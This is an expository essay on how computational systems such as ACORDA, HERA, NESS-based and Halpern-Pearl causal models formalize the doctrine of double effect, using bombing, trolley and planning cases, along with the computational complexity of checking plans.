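The wish may still have a place in the doctrine. Giebel (2016) reports Joshua Stuchlik's view that the doctrine was originally about whether an act is licit, meaning whether the agent acts well in performing it. In Mangan's version, too, a person may "licitly" perform the action. For Stuchlik, an act is permissible if someone with reasonable beliefs about the circumstances could perform it licitly. If reluctance is part of acting well, the calm bystander does something permissible without doing it licitly, since a reluctant person could have thrown the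 same switch licitly.

The bystander with the grudge would get the same verdict, so Stuchlik's distinction would move F3b out of the test for permissibility along with C5. Someone who wants to keep F3b in the test can still treat the wish as a matter of character, and require only that the agent choose the least harmful permitted way of reaching the goal. To check that, a program would have to compare the available actions, which C5a and C5b don't involve.

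## What if the harm was used but was not needed?

Pereira and Saptawijaya test whether the agent would have reached the goal without the harm. Their test gives the expected answers for the two bombings, but each program contains only one raid. Suppose both raids take place in the same war and either alone would have ended it. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes were each enough for the outcome. The war would have ended without the deaths in the terror raid, even though the terror bomber killed those people in order to end it.

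### Two raids in one war

We can almost get this case by pooling the seven rules of the two programs. But the rule that killing civilians spreads terror would also apply to the people near the military target, so the two groups of victims need different names. We write `kic(teb)` to mean that the terror raid (`teb`) kills civilians, and `kic(tab)` to mean that the tactical raid (`tab`) does. The pooled program then has two routes to the end of the war. The terror raid kills civilians, their deaths terrorize the enemy, and the terror ends the war. The tactical raid ends the war by hitting the military target, and separately kills the civilians nearby.

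Both raids are abducibles, so the computer must infer from the observation which of them happened. If the observation is only that the terror raid killed civilians and the war ended, `teb` alone explains it. A computer that selects the explanation with the fewest events will leave out the tactical raid, and the counterfactual will still be valid.

Pereira and Saptawijaya's procedure allows other observations, such as the leaves on the ground in their forest fire example. Here we can add `mil`, the observation that bombs hit the military target. Only the tactical raid explains `mil`, so the one remaining explanation is `teb` and `tab` together.

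The counterfactual is "if the terror raid had not killed civilians, the war would not have ended". As before, the computer makes `kic(teb)` false by intervention and works out what follows.

| Statement | As it happened | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs hit the civilian target | True | True |
| The terror raid kills civilians | True | False |
| The enemy feels terror | True | False |
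| Bombs hit the military target | True | True |
| The war ends | True | True |

The counterfactual is not valid, so the deaths count as a side effect and the terror raid is permissible. Yet the only change is that other aircraft bombed something else. The crew still killed civilians to frighten the enemy, and the enemy still felt terror.

The stricter "even if" version of the test doesn't help, because "even if the terror raid had not killed civilians, the war would still have ended" is valid. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test has the same problem, because the tactical raid still ends the war if we delete every axiom that mentions the victims of the terror raid.

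A condition on proportion does not distinguish the terror raid from the tactical raid here, although the doctrine is supposed to. Suppose each raid kills 100 civilians, and either raid alone would end the war and save 1,000 people. Given the tactical raid, the terror raid saves no one else, so it has a net value of −100 and fails. The tactical raid fails for the same reason given the terror raid. If the two raids are judged as one action, they have a net value of 800 and both pass.

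### Two allies

Pereira and Saptawijaya give an example close to this problem, in which two allied countries, *a* and *b*, jointly bomb civilians. The deaths caused by either country are enough to terrorize the enemy, and terror ends the war. If we remove only the killings by *a*, those by *b* still end the war, so the killings by *a* look like a side effect, and vice versa.

They fix this by putting both killings into the first half of the counterfactual, so that it reads "if neither country had killed civilians, the war would not have ended." This counterfactual is valid, so the bombing is impermissible. They justify combining the killings by saying that a single program represents the bombing as if one agent had carried it out.

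That suits allies with a shared plan. If *a* and *b* had never communicated and happened to attack on the same night, it would be hard to call them one agent, and each would be excused because of what the other did.

The remedy also fails for the terror and tactical raids. If neither raid had killed civilians, the bombs would still have hit the military target and the war would still have ended. Adding the military target to the antecedent would condemn the terror bomber, since the war would have continued if his raid had killed nobody *and* missed that target. But it would also condemn the ordinary tactical bomber, whose war would have continued under the same conditions even though the deaths did nothing to end it. A joint antecedent therefore needs a rule that excludes anything superfluous.

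### Following the chain of events

Another approach is to trace how the harm led to the good, ignoring what would have happened without the harm. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) describes a system built on this idea. The paper cites a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw another if she doesn't. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though it would have shattered without her throw.

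They used answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem as a set of rules and a solver searches for solutions, called stable models or answer sets. Their program keeps the facts of the case separate from the moral rules, because they objected that in ACORDA's programs the description of each case already contained the moral answer.

The factual part is a version of the event calculus with two kinds of event. An action needs an agent to perform it. An automatic event, such as a train hitting someone, happens as soon as its preconditions hold. Four rules define what is a consequence of what:

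- A fluent is a consequence of an event if the event occurs, has that fluent as an effect, and the fluent holds at the next moment.
- An event is a consequence of a fluent if the fluent is a precondition of the event, the fluent holds, and the event occurs.
- A consequence of a consequence is also a consequence.
- Everything that holds or occurs is a consequence of itself.

None of these rules refers to what would otherwise have happened. But in a trolley case the good result is a crash that doesn't occur, so Berreby and colleagues need a second relation. One event *prevents* a second event if it ends one of the second event's preconditions, directly or further back in the chain, while all the other preconditions hold and the second event never occurs. They include the clause about the other preconditions to ensure that the second event would have happened without the first, which reintroduces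 a counterfactual.

An event is undesirable if it takes away something a person has a right to, such as life. An action is impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that causes a desirable event or prevents another undesirable one.

Two more rules are meant for actions that work by preventing something desirable, but as printed they can never apply. Each requires the action to prevent an event, so that event does not occur. But each also requires it to have a consequence or prevent something else, which only events that occur can do.

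A single program models both the switch and the push. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one is on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker is on a bridge. If pushed, the onlooker lands on section 2, where the train hits and kills him at time 2, then stops. The solver derives that this crash prevents the crash into the five, so the push is impermissible. If the agent throws the switch, the train hits the person on the side track at time 4. That crash prevents nothing, so throwing the switch is permissible. Throwing the switch becomes impermissible if the groups on the two tracks change places.

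The published trace for the switch oddly puts the train in two places at time 1. At time 0, the switch moves the train to the side track, and an automatic event also moves it one section along the main track. This lasts until another event overtakes the train's progress on the main track.

The condition on proportion compares one bad event with one good event at a time. So an action that saved five people from one crash but caused three others, each killing two people, would pass even though six people died.

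### The two raids as a chain

To put the combined bombing into this system, we would need two automatic events. In one, the enemy surrenders out of terror, and in the other, it surrenders because it has lost the military target. Berreby and colleagues allow at most one automatic event at a time, so one surrender has to happen before the other.

Suppose the surrender from terror comes first. The deaths cause the terror, which causes the surrender, so the terror raid is impermissible, whatever the other aircraft did. The deaths near the military target lead to nothing good, so the tactical raid passes. The counterfactual test failed to produce these verdicts.

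If the enemy surrenders first because the military target was hit, and has no reason to surrender again, the deaths in the terror raid also lead to nothing good. The terror raid then passes, even though the crew did the same thing for the same reason as before. A trace of events can show whether a harm helped, but that doesn't show whether the agent was relying on it.

Prevention still has the original weakness. Suppose someone pulls the five people off the track just as the onlooker falls onto it. The train still stops against his body, but one precondition of the second crash is missing, so his death no longer prevents it. The means rule therefore doesn't apply. The proportion rule doesn't apply either, because it needs a good event to compare with the bad one and the push saved nobody, so the push is permissible.

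In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) list a separate principle against actions with purely bad consequences. Berreby's group formalized this principle in 2017, and adding it would forbid this push. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) go beyond the events themselves and ask whether an outcome was avoidable.

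### What if the good always follows?

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, also avoid asking whether the harm was needed. In their model, a decision leads to an event, and the event changes a list of facts, such as whether a person is alive. They write

`p ⊢ Fq`

to mean that fact *p* is a way to obtain fact *q*. The symbol `F` comes from temporal logic and means "eventually", so the formula says that if *p* occurs, *q* will follow sooner or later in every possible future. A decision is acceptable if it is good or neutral in itself, if no negative fact is a way to obtain a positive one, and if the negative facts are proportionate to the positive ones.

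The deaths in the terror raid are enough to end the war, so this formula counts them as a means even when a second raid would also have ended it. But the deaths near the military target occur only when the bombs hit that target, so the war eventually ends in every future that contains those deaths. Taken literally, the formula therefore counts them as a means too and forbids the tactical raid. Bonnemains and colleagues avoid such results by stating which facts lead to which, instead of having the computer work it out.

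In the footbridge case, their model rejects both options. It rejects pushing the man because they grade the act as bad in itself and because his death is a means of saving the five. It rejects doing nothing because five deaths are out of proportion to the one life spared. ACORDA, by contrast, always allowed the bystander on the bridge to watch without intervening.

Their main example is a military drone on its way to destroy a launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone gets there, a missile heads for a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which would destroy the drone and leave the factory exposed, or it can destroy the launcher and let the civilians come to harm.

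Under the doctrine, blocking the missile is unacceptable because the drone's destruction, a negative fact, is what saves the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues see this as a difficulty for the doctrine and ask whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on how the model compares several effects at once. They assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone, and they try two criteria:

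- Each negative fact must be proportionate to at least one positive fact. The decision passes, because of the factory.
- For each positive fact, at least one negative fact must be proportionate to it. The decision fails, because of the drone.

Neither criterion is satisfactory. The first would allow any number of harms as long as each was small enough on its own. Under the second, an extra benefit can make a decision worse, since destroying the launcher would pass if its only benefit were saving the factory.

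They acknowledge that a designer has to make other judgments. Proportion depends partly on personal conviction, and the grade of a decision can depend on its setting. For instance, informing on someone in 1945 might be graded differently from reporting an ordinary criminal. The model also treats all facts as certain and leaves out intention, on the assumption that the agent never wants anything bad to happen.

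Sarmiento and colleagues object to models of this type because attaching the deaths directly to the decision makes pulling a lever much like shooting someone. They would instead model the lever as moving the trolley, and have the computer calculate whom the trolley kills.

### Necessary to something sufficient

To work this out, Sarmiento and colleagues borrow the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") from the legal scholar Richard Wright. Under this test, a condition was a cause of an outcome if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for that outcome.

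Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate this with two factories on a lake, one making loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicines. The wastewater from either is enough to shut down a village's drinking water. If both start production at once, each belongs to its own sufficient set, so both are causes. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, it alone is the cause, because it has already cut off the water. Under the usual legal test, an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, so neither factory is a cause in either version. Sarmiento and colleagues say that little work in computational ethics calculates causes at all, and that much of the work that does relies on this test.

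The NESS test also works for the two raids. Suppose they end the war together. The deaths in the terror raid are a cause because they and the way the enemy responds to terror form a set of conditions sufficient to end the war, and the set isn't sufficient without the deaths. The deaths near the military target aren't necessary to any sufficient set, because hitting the target is enough without them.

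Unlike Berreby's system, this one lets several events happen at once, which the simultaneous version requires. Sarmiento and colleagues also prove that their logic program finds exactly the causes that their formal version of the test defines. Two of them, Bourgne and Ganascia, had worked on the 2015 system, and they now consider its inability to handle overdetermination an important limitation.

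### Holding other facts fixed

The most influential definition of an actual cause, an event that in fact brought about an outcome in a particular case, comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It keeps the counterfactual test but lets us hold some other facts fixed while we run it. There are three versions. In the latest, from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a fact or combination of facts X caused an outcome if:

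1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. If X had been different, and some set of other facts (possibly empty) had stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

Suppose this time that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock never hits the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same test doesn't make Billy's throw a cause, because we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, when in fact it hit.

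This gives the right answer by imagining that a perfectly aimed rock misses a bottle with nothing in the way. Sarmiento and colleagues quote Halpern's admission that such a step is "sort of violating the way the world works", and they prefer the NESS test partly for this reason.

For the two raids, let C be the deaths in the terror raid, T the enemy's terror, M the hit on the military target and E the end of the war. The equations are

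T = C, E = T or M,

and all four variables are true. If we make C false, the war still ends because of M, and holding T or M at its actual value can only help to end it. C by itself is therefore not a cause. If we make C and M both false, the war continues, and neither change is enough alone. The combination of C and M is the cause, and each is *part of a cause*.

The third condition adds the limit that the joint antecedent lacked. It excludes the deaths near the military target, because removing them from any combination makes no difference.

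Halpern and Pearl's two earlier versions also let us, within limits, set other facts to values they did not actually have. If we suppose that the bombs missed the military target, the end of the war depends on C, so in those versions C is a cause by itself.

| Test | Deaths in the terror raid | Deaths near the military target |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual | Side effect | Side effect |
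| Berreby and colleagues' chain, if terror brings the first surrender | Means | Side effect |
| Bonnemains and colleagues' formula, taken literally | Means | Means |
| NESS test | Means | Side effect |
| Halpern and Pearl's two earlier versions | Means | Side effect |
| Halpern's version, counting only whole causes | Side effect | Side effect |
| Halpern's version, counting parts of causes | Means | Side effect |

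A programmer using the 2015 definition would therefore have to forbid any harm that is part of a cause of the good. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under this definition.

Even then, the verdict depends on which variables are in the model. Let N stand for "the enemy feels terror and the bombs missed the military target", and replace the equation for the end of the war with

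E = M or N.

The war still ends in the same circumstances as before. But N is actually false, so we may hold it false, and then the war continues if M is false. M is therefore a cause by itself. This makes C superfluous in the combination of C and M, so C is not even part of a cause, and the terror raid passes. If we instead add a variable for losing the target *without* terror, C is a cause and M is not.

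Halpern makes the same change in an example where lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and all three versions of the definition give the same result. He regards this as an advantage, because the variables show which details of the mechanism the modeller cares about. It is awkward for the doctrine of double effect, because two people could agree completely about which raids would have ended the war and still disagree about whether the terror bomber's victims were a means.

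### No agreed definition

Researchers have not settled on one definition since. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) sets out all three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition, while *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts the 2015 version. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of proposals and counterexamples, and notes that some philosophers now argue for several notions of actual cause instead of one. The algorithms in *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) let users supply their own test for the definition's crucial second condition, partly because there is no consensus on it.

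Overdetermined outcomes, which can come about in either of two ways, remain a hard case. Liu and Belle (2025) call them "a common thorn" in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*. In one example, a robot whose goal is to hold at least one of two objects picks up C and then D. Their definition makes the two actions together the cause, although the first alone achieved the goal. They accept that some readers will find this counterintuitive. They also doubt that adding variables to a Halpern-Pearl model is a real solution, since a variable such as "C achieved the goal" already encodes the answer.

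Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, use the order of events to identify the action that brought about the outcome. They then remove that action and any later ones whose effect it forestalled. If the outcome no longer follows, the action was the cause. They prove that this check agrees with a definition that doesn't use counterfactuals. If the terror raid ended the war first, removing both raids would let the war continue, so the terror raid would be the cause. If the tactical raid ended the war first, the terror raid would not be the cause, as in Berreby's system.

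*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) extends the 2015 definition to any logic that has counterfactuals, including logics with operators for belief. On this account, A caused B if both are true and there is some other truth C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. As before, A must contain nothing superfluous. A logic like DCEC could then treat an agent's beliefs as causes or effects, which Halpern and Pearl's definition does not allow. But the results are only as reliable as the counterfactuals used, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's rule can be used to prove both that P1 would have died without the rescue and that P1 would have lived without it.

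## How is a whole plan checked, and at what cost?

Most of the cases so far involve a single act. But a robot usually needs several steps to complete a task, and a harm at one step may be what makes a later step possible. The main work on judging whole plans builds on a causal model of single acts that Martin Mose Bentzen designed with robots in mind.

Bentzen's test case came from an experiment by the roboticist Alan Winfield, in which one robot had to rescue two others that stood in for people. According to Robohub's *experiments designing an ethical robot*, the rescuer typically saved one, turned briefly toward the other and gave up. In one run it dithered so much that it saved neither.

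*The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (Bentzen, 2016) adds intentions and utilities to a causal model and writes the doctrine as a formula. An action is permissible if the formula is true in the model. In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016), Bentzen argues that double effect should be reserved for disasters and war, and that most civilian robots should follow a stricter rule, under which an action must make things better for most of the people involved and worse for none.

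### A robot that lies to Mr. Smith

Bentzen's model became the basis for HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes the library's models, which require much the same information as the model of the smart home on fire, including an equation for each consequence and a utility for every action and consequence.

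HERA uses the plain counterfactual test for causes, without Halpern and Pearl's refinements. The formula `x ⇝ y` means that *x* and *y* are both true, and that *y* becomes false if an intervention makes *x* false. An action then complies with the doctrine if it meets five conditions:

1. The utility of the action itself is at least 0.
2. The agent intends no consequence with a negative utility.
3. The agent intends at least one consequence with a positive utility.
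4. There is no negative consequence *x* and positive consequence *y* such that `x ⇝ y`.
5. The utilities of the action's consequences add up to more than 0.

In one example, a care robot looks after Mr. Smith, an elderly man who won't exercise. The robot tells him that it will go to the junkyard unless it can motivate him. This is a lie, but it works. The equations form a chain:

- `c1 := lie` (Mr. Smith has a false belief)
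- `c2 := c1` (he is motivated)
- `c3 := c2` (he exercises)
- `c4 := c3` (he is healthy)

The false belief has a utility of −1, his health has a utility of 5, and everything else, including the lie, has a utility of 0. The robot intends only to lie and to make him healthy.

The lie meets conditions 1, 2 and 3, and the total for condition 5 is 4. To check condition 4, HERA makes `c1` false. Mr. Smith then has no motivation, doesn't exercise and isn't healthy, so `c1 ⇝ c4` is true and the lie is impermissible. Raising the value of his health to 500 would not make the lie permissible, because condition 4 doesn't compare amounts.

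A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself can move the −1 from the false belief to the lie. The lie is still impermissible, but it now fails condition 1 and passes condition 4, because no consequence is negative.

Condition 4, like F4, causes problems in medical cases. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Bob has his leg amputated to survive. The paper's Kantian rule permits this because Bob benefits from the goal, whereas double effect never allows a bad means.

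### The man who would have drowned anyway

HERA can also be surprisingly permissive. Suppose an overloaded boat with four people aboard is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he dies and the other three live. If they do nothing, all four drown. HERA permits throwing him overboard.

Lindner and colleagues explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of his death, since he would have drowned anyway. HERA therefore doesn't count his death as a consequence of the throw and leaves it out of the total for condition 5. The same reasoning would excuse killing anyone who was about to die of something else.

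The throw would pass condition 4 even if his death counted. If an intervention keeps him alive in the water, the boat still floats, because removing his weight is enough.

The conditions don't fit inaction well either. In HERA's models, refraining has no consequences, so there is no positive consequence to intend, and the total for condition 5 is 0. Read literally, the conditions forbid refraining in every case. Lindner and colleagues say at one point that the doctrine doesn't apply to refraining, and at another that it permits the robot not to lie.

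All these verdicts depend on the utilities, which may be uncertain. HERA can handle this by assigning probabilities to several models with different utilities. Lindner and colleagues try this on a robot that starts with no information about whether baking a cake is good or bad, or whether killing three people is. Each act starts with a 0.5 probability of being permissible under the doctrine. After the robot observes somebody praising a cake and somebody condemning a death, the probability rises to 0.8 for baking and falls to 0.2 for killing.

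### From one act to several

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) presents a way to judge the output of a planning system, or planner. In its planning language, each variable has a list of possible values, and a fact is a variable with one of its values, such as "the lever is on the left". An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which may depend on the circumstances. Events such as the trolley moving forward happen at fixed times without any action by the agent.

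The modeller also supplies a starting state, a goal, and a utility for each action and fact. A plan complies with the doctrine if:

1. No action in the plan has a negative utility.
2. At least one fact in the goal has a positive utility.
3. No fact in the goal has a negative utility.
4. No bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
5. The utilities of all the facts in the final state add up to more than 0.

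The goal stands for the agent's intention here. A modeller would represent the bystander with the grudge by adding P3's death to the bystander's goal, and the bystander's plan would then fail condition 3.

To check condition 4, the computer removes a harmful effect from one or more of the actions that produce it, then runs the plan again. If some part of the goal is no longer true at the end, the harm is a means. Removing an effect can leave a later action without its preconditions, which would make the altered plan invalid under the usual rules. Lindner and colleagues instead have the computer skip any action that has become impossible and continue with the next.

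### Knocking out the guard

Suppose P3 is guarding the switch and won't let anyone near it. Track 2 is empty. The agent's plan has two steps:

1. *Knock out P3.* The effect is that P3 is unconscious.
2. *Throw the switch.* The precondition is that P3 is unconscious, and the effect is that the switch points to track 2.

The trolley arrives after the second step and kills P1 and P2 if the switch still points to track 1. The goal is for P1 and P2 to survive. Let their survival be worth 1 each, let P3's being unconscious be worth −1, and let both actions be neutral so that condition 1 doesn't decide whether the plan is permissible.

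The full plan ends with P1 and P2 alive and P3 unconscious, for a total of 1. If we remove the effect "P3 is unconscious" from the first step, the agent can't throw the switch, so the computer skips the second step and the trolley kills P1 and P2. Knocking out P3 was therefore a means, and the plan is impermissible.

Suppose P3 is not guarding the switch, so the second step has no precondition, but the agent knocks him out first anyway. Removing the harm to P3 would change nothing for P1 and P2, so that harm isn't a means. The other four conditions also hold, so the plan is permissible. The doctrine as written here therefore permits a pointless assault, although it forbids one that the rescue requires. A modeller could forbid both plans by grading the assault itself as bad.

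Both plans violate a separate *do-no-harm* principle defined by Lindner and colleagues. It requires that every bad fact in the final state would still hold no matter which steps the agent skipped. If the agent skips the first step, P3 stays conscious, so the harm was avoidable. Condition 4 alone is their *do-no-instrumental-harm* principle.

A plan can avoid harm in this sense and still use harm as a means. Lindner and colleagues show this with an abstract example, but a medical one also works. A patient will die tonight whatever anyone does. A doctor kills him this afternoon and transplants his liver into someone else. The plan satisfies do-no-harm because the patient is dead in the final state whichever steps the doctor skips. But if we remove the death from the first step, the transplant can't go ahead, so the death was a means.

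### One harm, several times over

To show that an effect was a means, we sometimes have to remove it from several actions at once. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a plan that turns on an electric light and also lights a candle, so that somebody can see an object. If we remove the effect from only one of these actions, the room is still bright enough. Only removing it from both shows that lighting the room was a means.

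Always removing every occurrence of an action doesn't work either. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light in the same final state, but removing only one changes it. The computer therefore has to try every combination of removals.

This check handles the case of two allies whose attacks were each enough to end the war, provided the model treats their victims' deaths as the same fact. It still does not rule out the terror raid if the same plan includes a tactical raid, because bombs still hit the military target after every civilian death has been removed.

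The printed definition also has a gap, because it removes effects only from the agent's own actions. If a modeller represents dropping the bombs as an action and the explosion as an event, the deaths are effects of the explosion. The check then can't remove them, so they can't count as a means even if they end the war.

Condition 5 has a different problem, because it counts everything in the final state, including facts the plan did not affect. Suppose an agent saves P1 by sending the trolley toward two other people. With each survival worth 1 and each death −1, the total is −1 and the plan fails. If the modeller adds three people waiting safely on a platform, the total rises to 2 and the plan passes. HERA avoids this by counting only the consequences of the action.

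### A shorter test for planners

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had proposed a much simpler test for means in a plan, which Lindner and colleagues quote and criticize in another version of their paper. Under this test, one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action produces the other effect, but the two actions need not be related.

In their counterexample, a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, then serves Bob, then Alice. Bob's wanting tea is a precondition of serving Bob, and the robot serves Alice later, so by the printed test, Bob's wanting tea is a means to Alice's having tea. If we remove Bob's wish and run the plan again, the robot skips Bob and still serves Alice, so the removal test gives the sensible answer that Bob's wish is not a means to Alice's having tea.

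The mistake matters more when somebody gets hurt. In one plan, the agent throws the switch, which kills P3 as a side effect, then covers P3's body, then leads a passenger out of a burning carriage. P3's death is a precondition of covering the body, and the rescue comes later, so the death counts as a means to the rescue. The death doesn't count as a means if the agent rescues the passenger before covering the body.

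The printed test can also miss a real means. In the plan to knock out the guard, the harm is a precondition of throwing the switch, which is the last step. Because no later action produces anything, the test detects no means.

### How hard is it to check?

The removal test is more accurate, but it can take far longer. Lindner and colleagues worked out how much computation it takes to check a given plan under six principles. The verdicts below are for the standard switch and footbridge cases, with five people on the main track.

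| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Throw the switch | Push the man | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Permissible | Impermissible | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Skipping steps would not avoid any final harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No final harm is a means to the goal | Permissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |
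| Double effect | It meets all five conditions | Permissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable state is better than its final state | Permissible | Permissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would avoid any final harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | PSPACE-complete |

*Polynomial time* means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually treat problems that can be solved in polynomial time as manageable. To check a plan against deontology, the computer only has to read through the plan and look up the utility of each action.

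Checking that a plan never uses a harm as a means is in *co-NP*, which means that every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The proof names the harm and the effects to remove, and the computer checks it by running the altered plan once. Nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for proving a "yes" answer. In the worst case the computer has to try every combination of effects to remove, and if a harmful effect occurs 30 times, there are 1,073,741,823 combinations.

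*PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of co-NP, and most computer scientists believe it also includes harder problems. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is at least as hard as everything else in the class.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the co-NP problems are this hard by translating logic puzzles into plans. Solving such a puzzle means making each of several statements true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Keeping or removing a step of the plan makes one statement true or false, so finding removals that show the plan is impermissible solves the puzzle.

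These are worst cases. If every harmful effect occurs only once in a plan, as it does when the agent knocks out the guard, double effect is quick to check because there is only one removal to try for each harm. The do-no-harm principle remains hard to check, because the check covers every combination of actions that could be skipped, and a plan with 30 actions has over a billion combinations however few harms it causes. Both checks eventually finish, but a search for a proof in DCEC is not guaranteed to.

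### Checking a plan and finding one

All these results assume that somebody has already supplied the plan. Under double effect, the computer needs to examine only that plan and altered copies of it. Under utilitarianism or Asimov's law, it must compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done, so checking a plan already involves searching for others.

Finding a plan that double effect permits is at least as hard as ordinary planning, where deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Any planning problem can be turned into a double-effect problem by giving the goal a utility of 1 and every other fact and every action a utility of 0. Every plan that reaches the goal then satisfies all five conditions, so finding a permissible plan is the same as finding any plan.

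In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2023) studies the search for the best plan by giving the agent an imaginary oracle that instantly returns the value of any plan's outcome. Finding the best of *n* single actions takes *n* queries. If the agent may combine any number of them, it needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries, one for each combination, because two actions together may be better or worse than the sum of their separate values. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 plans if the order also matters.

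Even perfect foresight would therefore not make the best plan easy to find. Double effect is less demanding, since a plan can satisfy it without being the best. Stenseke points out that moral rules can save time in this way, but that somebody has to learn or justify the rules beforehand. For example, checking the first condition of double effect takes almost no time because the modeller has already decided which actions are bad.

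A similar gap between checking a plan and finding one appears in a system that doesn't use the doctrine. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and also dangerous near an operating theatre. The robot ranks avoiding danger as its top value, with avoiding annoyance below it. The goal of arriving on time normally comes last, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, that goal moves above avoiding annoyance, and the robot uses the horn unless it is near the theatre.

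Grandi and colleagues prove that a computer can compare two given plans in polynomial time, but that deciding whether a better plan of limited length exists is PSPACE-complete. The comparison is fast because the computer runs each plan once and checks which values it satisfies. It doesn't test what would have happened without a particular effect, which is the step that makes double effect computationally hard to check. Without that test, the system can't distinguish a harm the robot uses from one it merely causes. It can detect harms along the way, since a value can require that something dangerous *never* happen. Lindner and colleagues evaluate only the final state, so a modeller who wants to count an injury that later heals has to add a permanent fact recording it.

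### Explaining a rejection

Because each principle is a list of conditions, a program can report which conditions a plan fails. For the push, the planning system reports that pushing is bad in itself and that the man's death is a means. HERA runs on a robot called IMMANUEL, which uses stored sentence patterns to turn such results into speech. The robot can say that the doctrine forbids a lie because "doing so would mean to utilize a bad means".

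People often want to know why the program didn't choose something else. The system in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* lets a user propose a change. In the paper's example, a care robot plans to tell an elderly man called Frank that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. A moderator suggests that it beg him to exercise. The system then works in four steps:

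1. It adds the suggestion to the planning problem as a constraint, so that the new plan must include begging and may not include lying.
2. It runs the same planner on the altered problem.
3. It checks that the new plan would also work in the original problem.
4. It judges both plans by a principle the moderator has chosen, and puts the reasons side by side.

Here the moderator chooses deontology. The explanation is that the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, whereas the alternative is permissible because begging him is not bad.

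This shows the moderator which action caused the problem, but the only reason given is the grade that the modeller assigned to lying. A moderator who disagreed with that grade would learn nothing more by asking. The test for means allows a fuller answer, because the computer can describe the removal that made the plan fail. In the guard case, it could report that if P3 had stayed conscious, the agent could not have reached the switch, and P1 and P2 would have died. Someone who knows another way to reach the switch could then correct the model.

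## Why do the systems disagree about the loop track?

Thomson's loop case adds a piece of track to the switch case. The agent can still turn the trolley away from five people and onto a side track where one man is standing, but the side track now loops back toward the five. If the trolley did not hit the man and stop, it would come round and kill them from the other direction.

As on the footbridge, the five survive only because the trolley hits somebody, so double effect seems to forbid turning the trolley. Thomson thought turning it was permissible, since an extra bit of track could hardly matter morally. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, describes how Thomson used this judgment to argue for giving up the doctrine.

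In Thomson's layout the five also protect the man, because without them the trolley would run round the loop the other way and hit him from behind. Michael Costa argued that this partly explains why the agent may turn the trolley. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, removes this threat to the man by stipulating that without the five the trolley would carry on harmlessly down the main line. The computational versions also leave the threat out.

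### A case with no agreed answer

Most moral philosophers who have given an opinion, in print or to Otsuka in person, think the agent may turn the trolley. The public is more divided. Of the people Hauser and colleagues asked about Ned's case, a version of the loop, 56% said he may throw the switch (95% confidence interval 53% to 59%). Mikhail's summary of the trolley cases nevertheless lists the loop as impermissible.

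Pereira and Saptawijaya have used both results. Their ACORDA paper tries to match Mikhail's verdict, and their later paper on counterfactuals cites the 56% in support of the opposite verdict. Neither verdict is a very good benchmark for a program, because more than two-fifths of Hauser's respondents disagreed with each one.

The answers may not be stable either. According to the abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *Quoth the philosopher* (2013), Liao and three colleagues found that intuitions about the loop vary with the context in which people consider it, and argued that this undermines the intuitions' value as evidence. The 56% comes only from people's first answers, so it doesn't measure what they would say after reading other cases.

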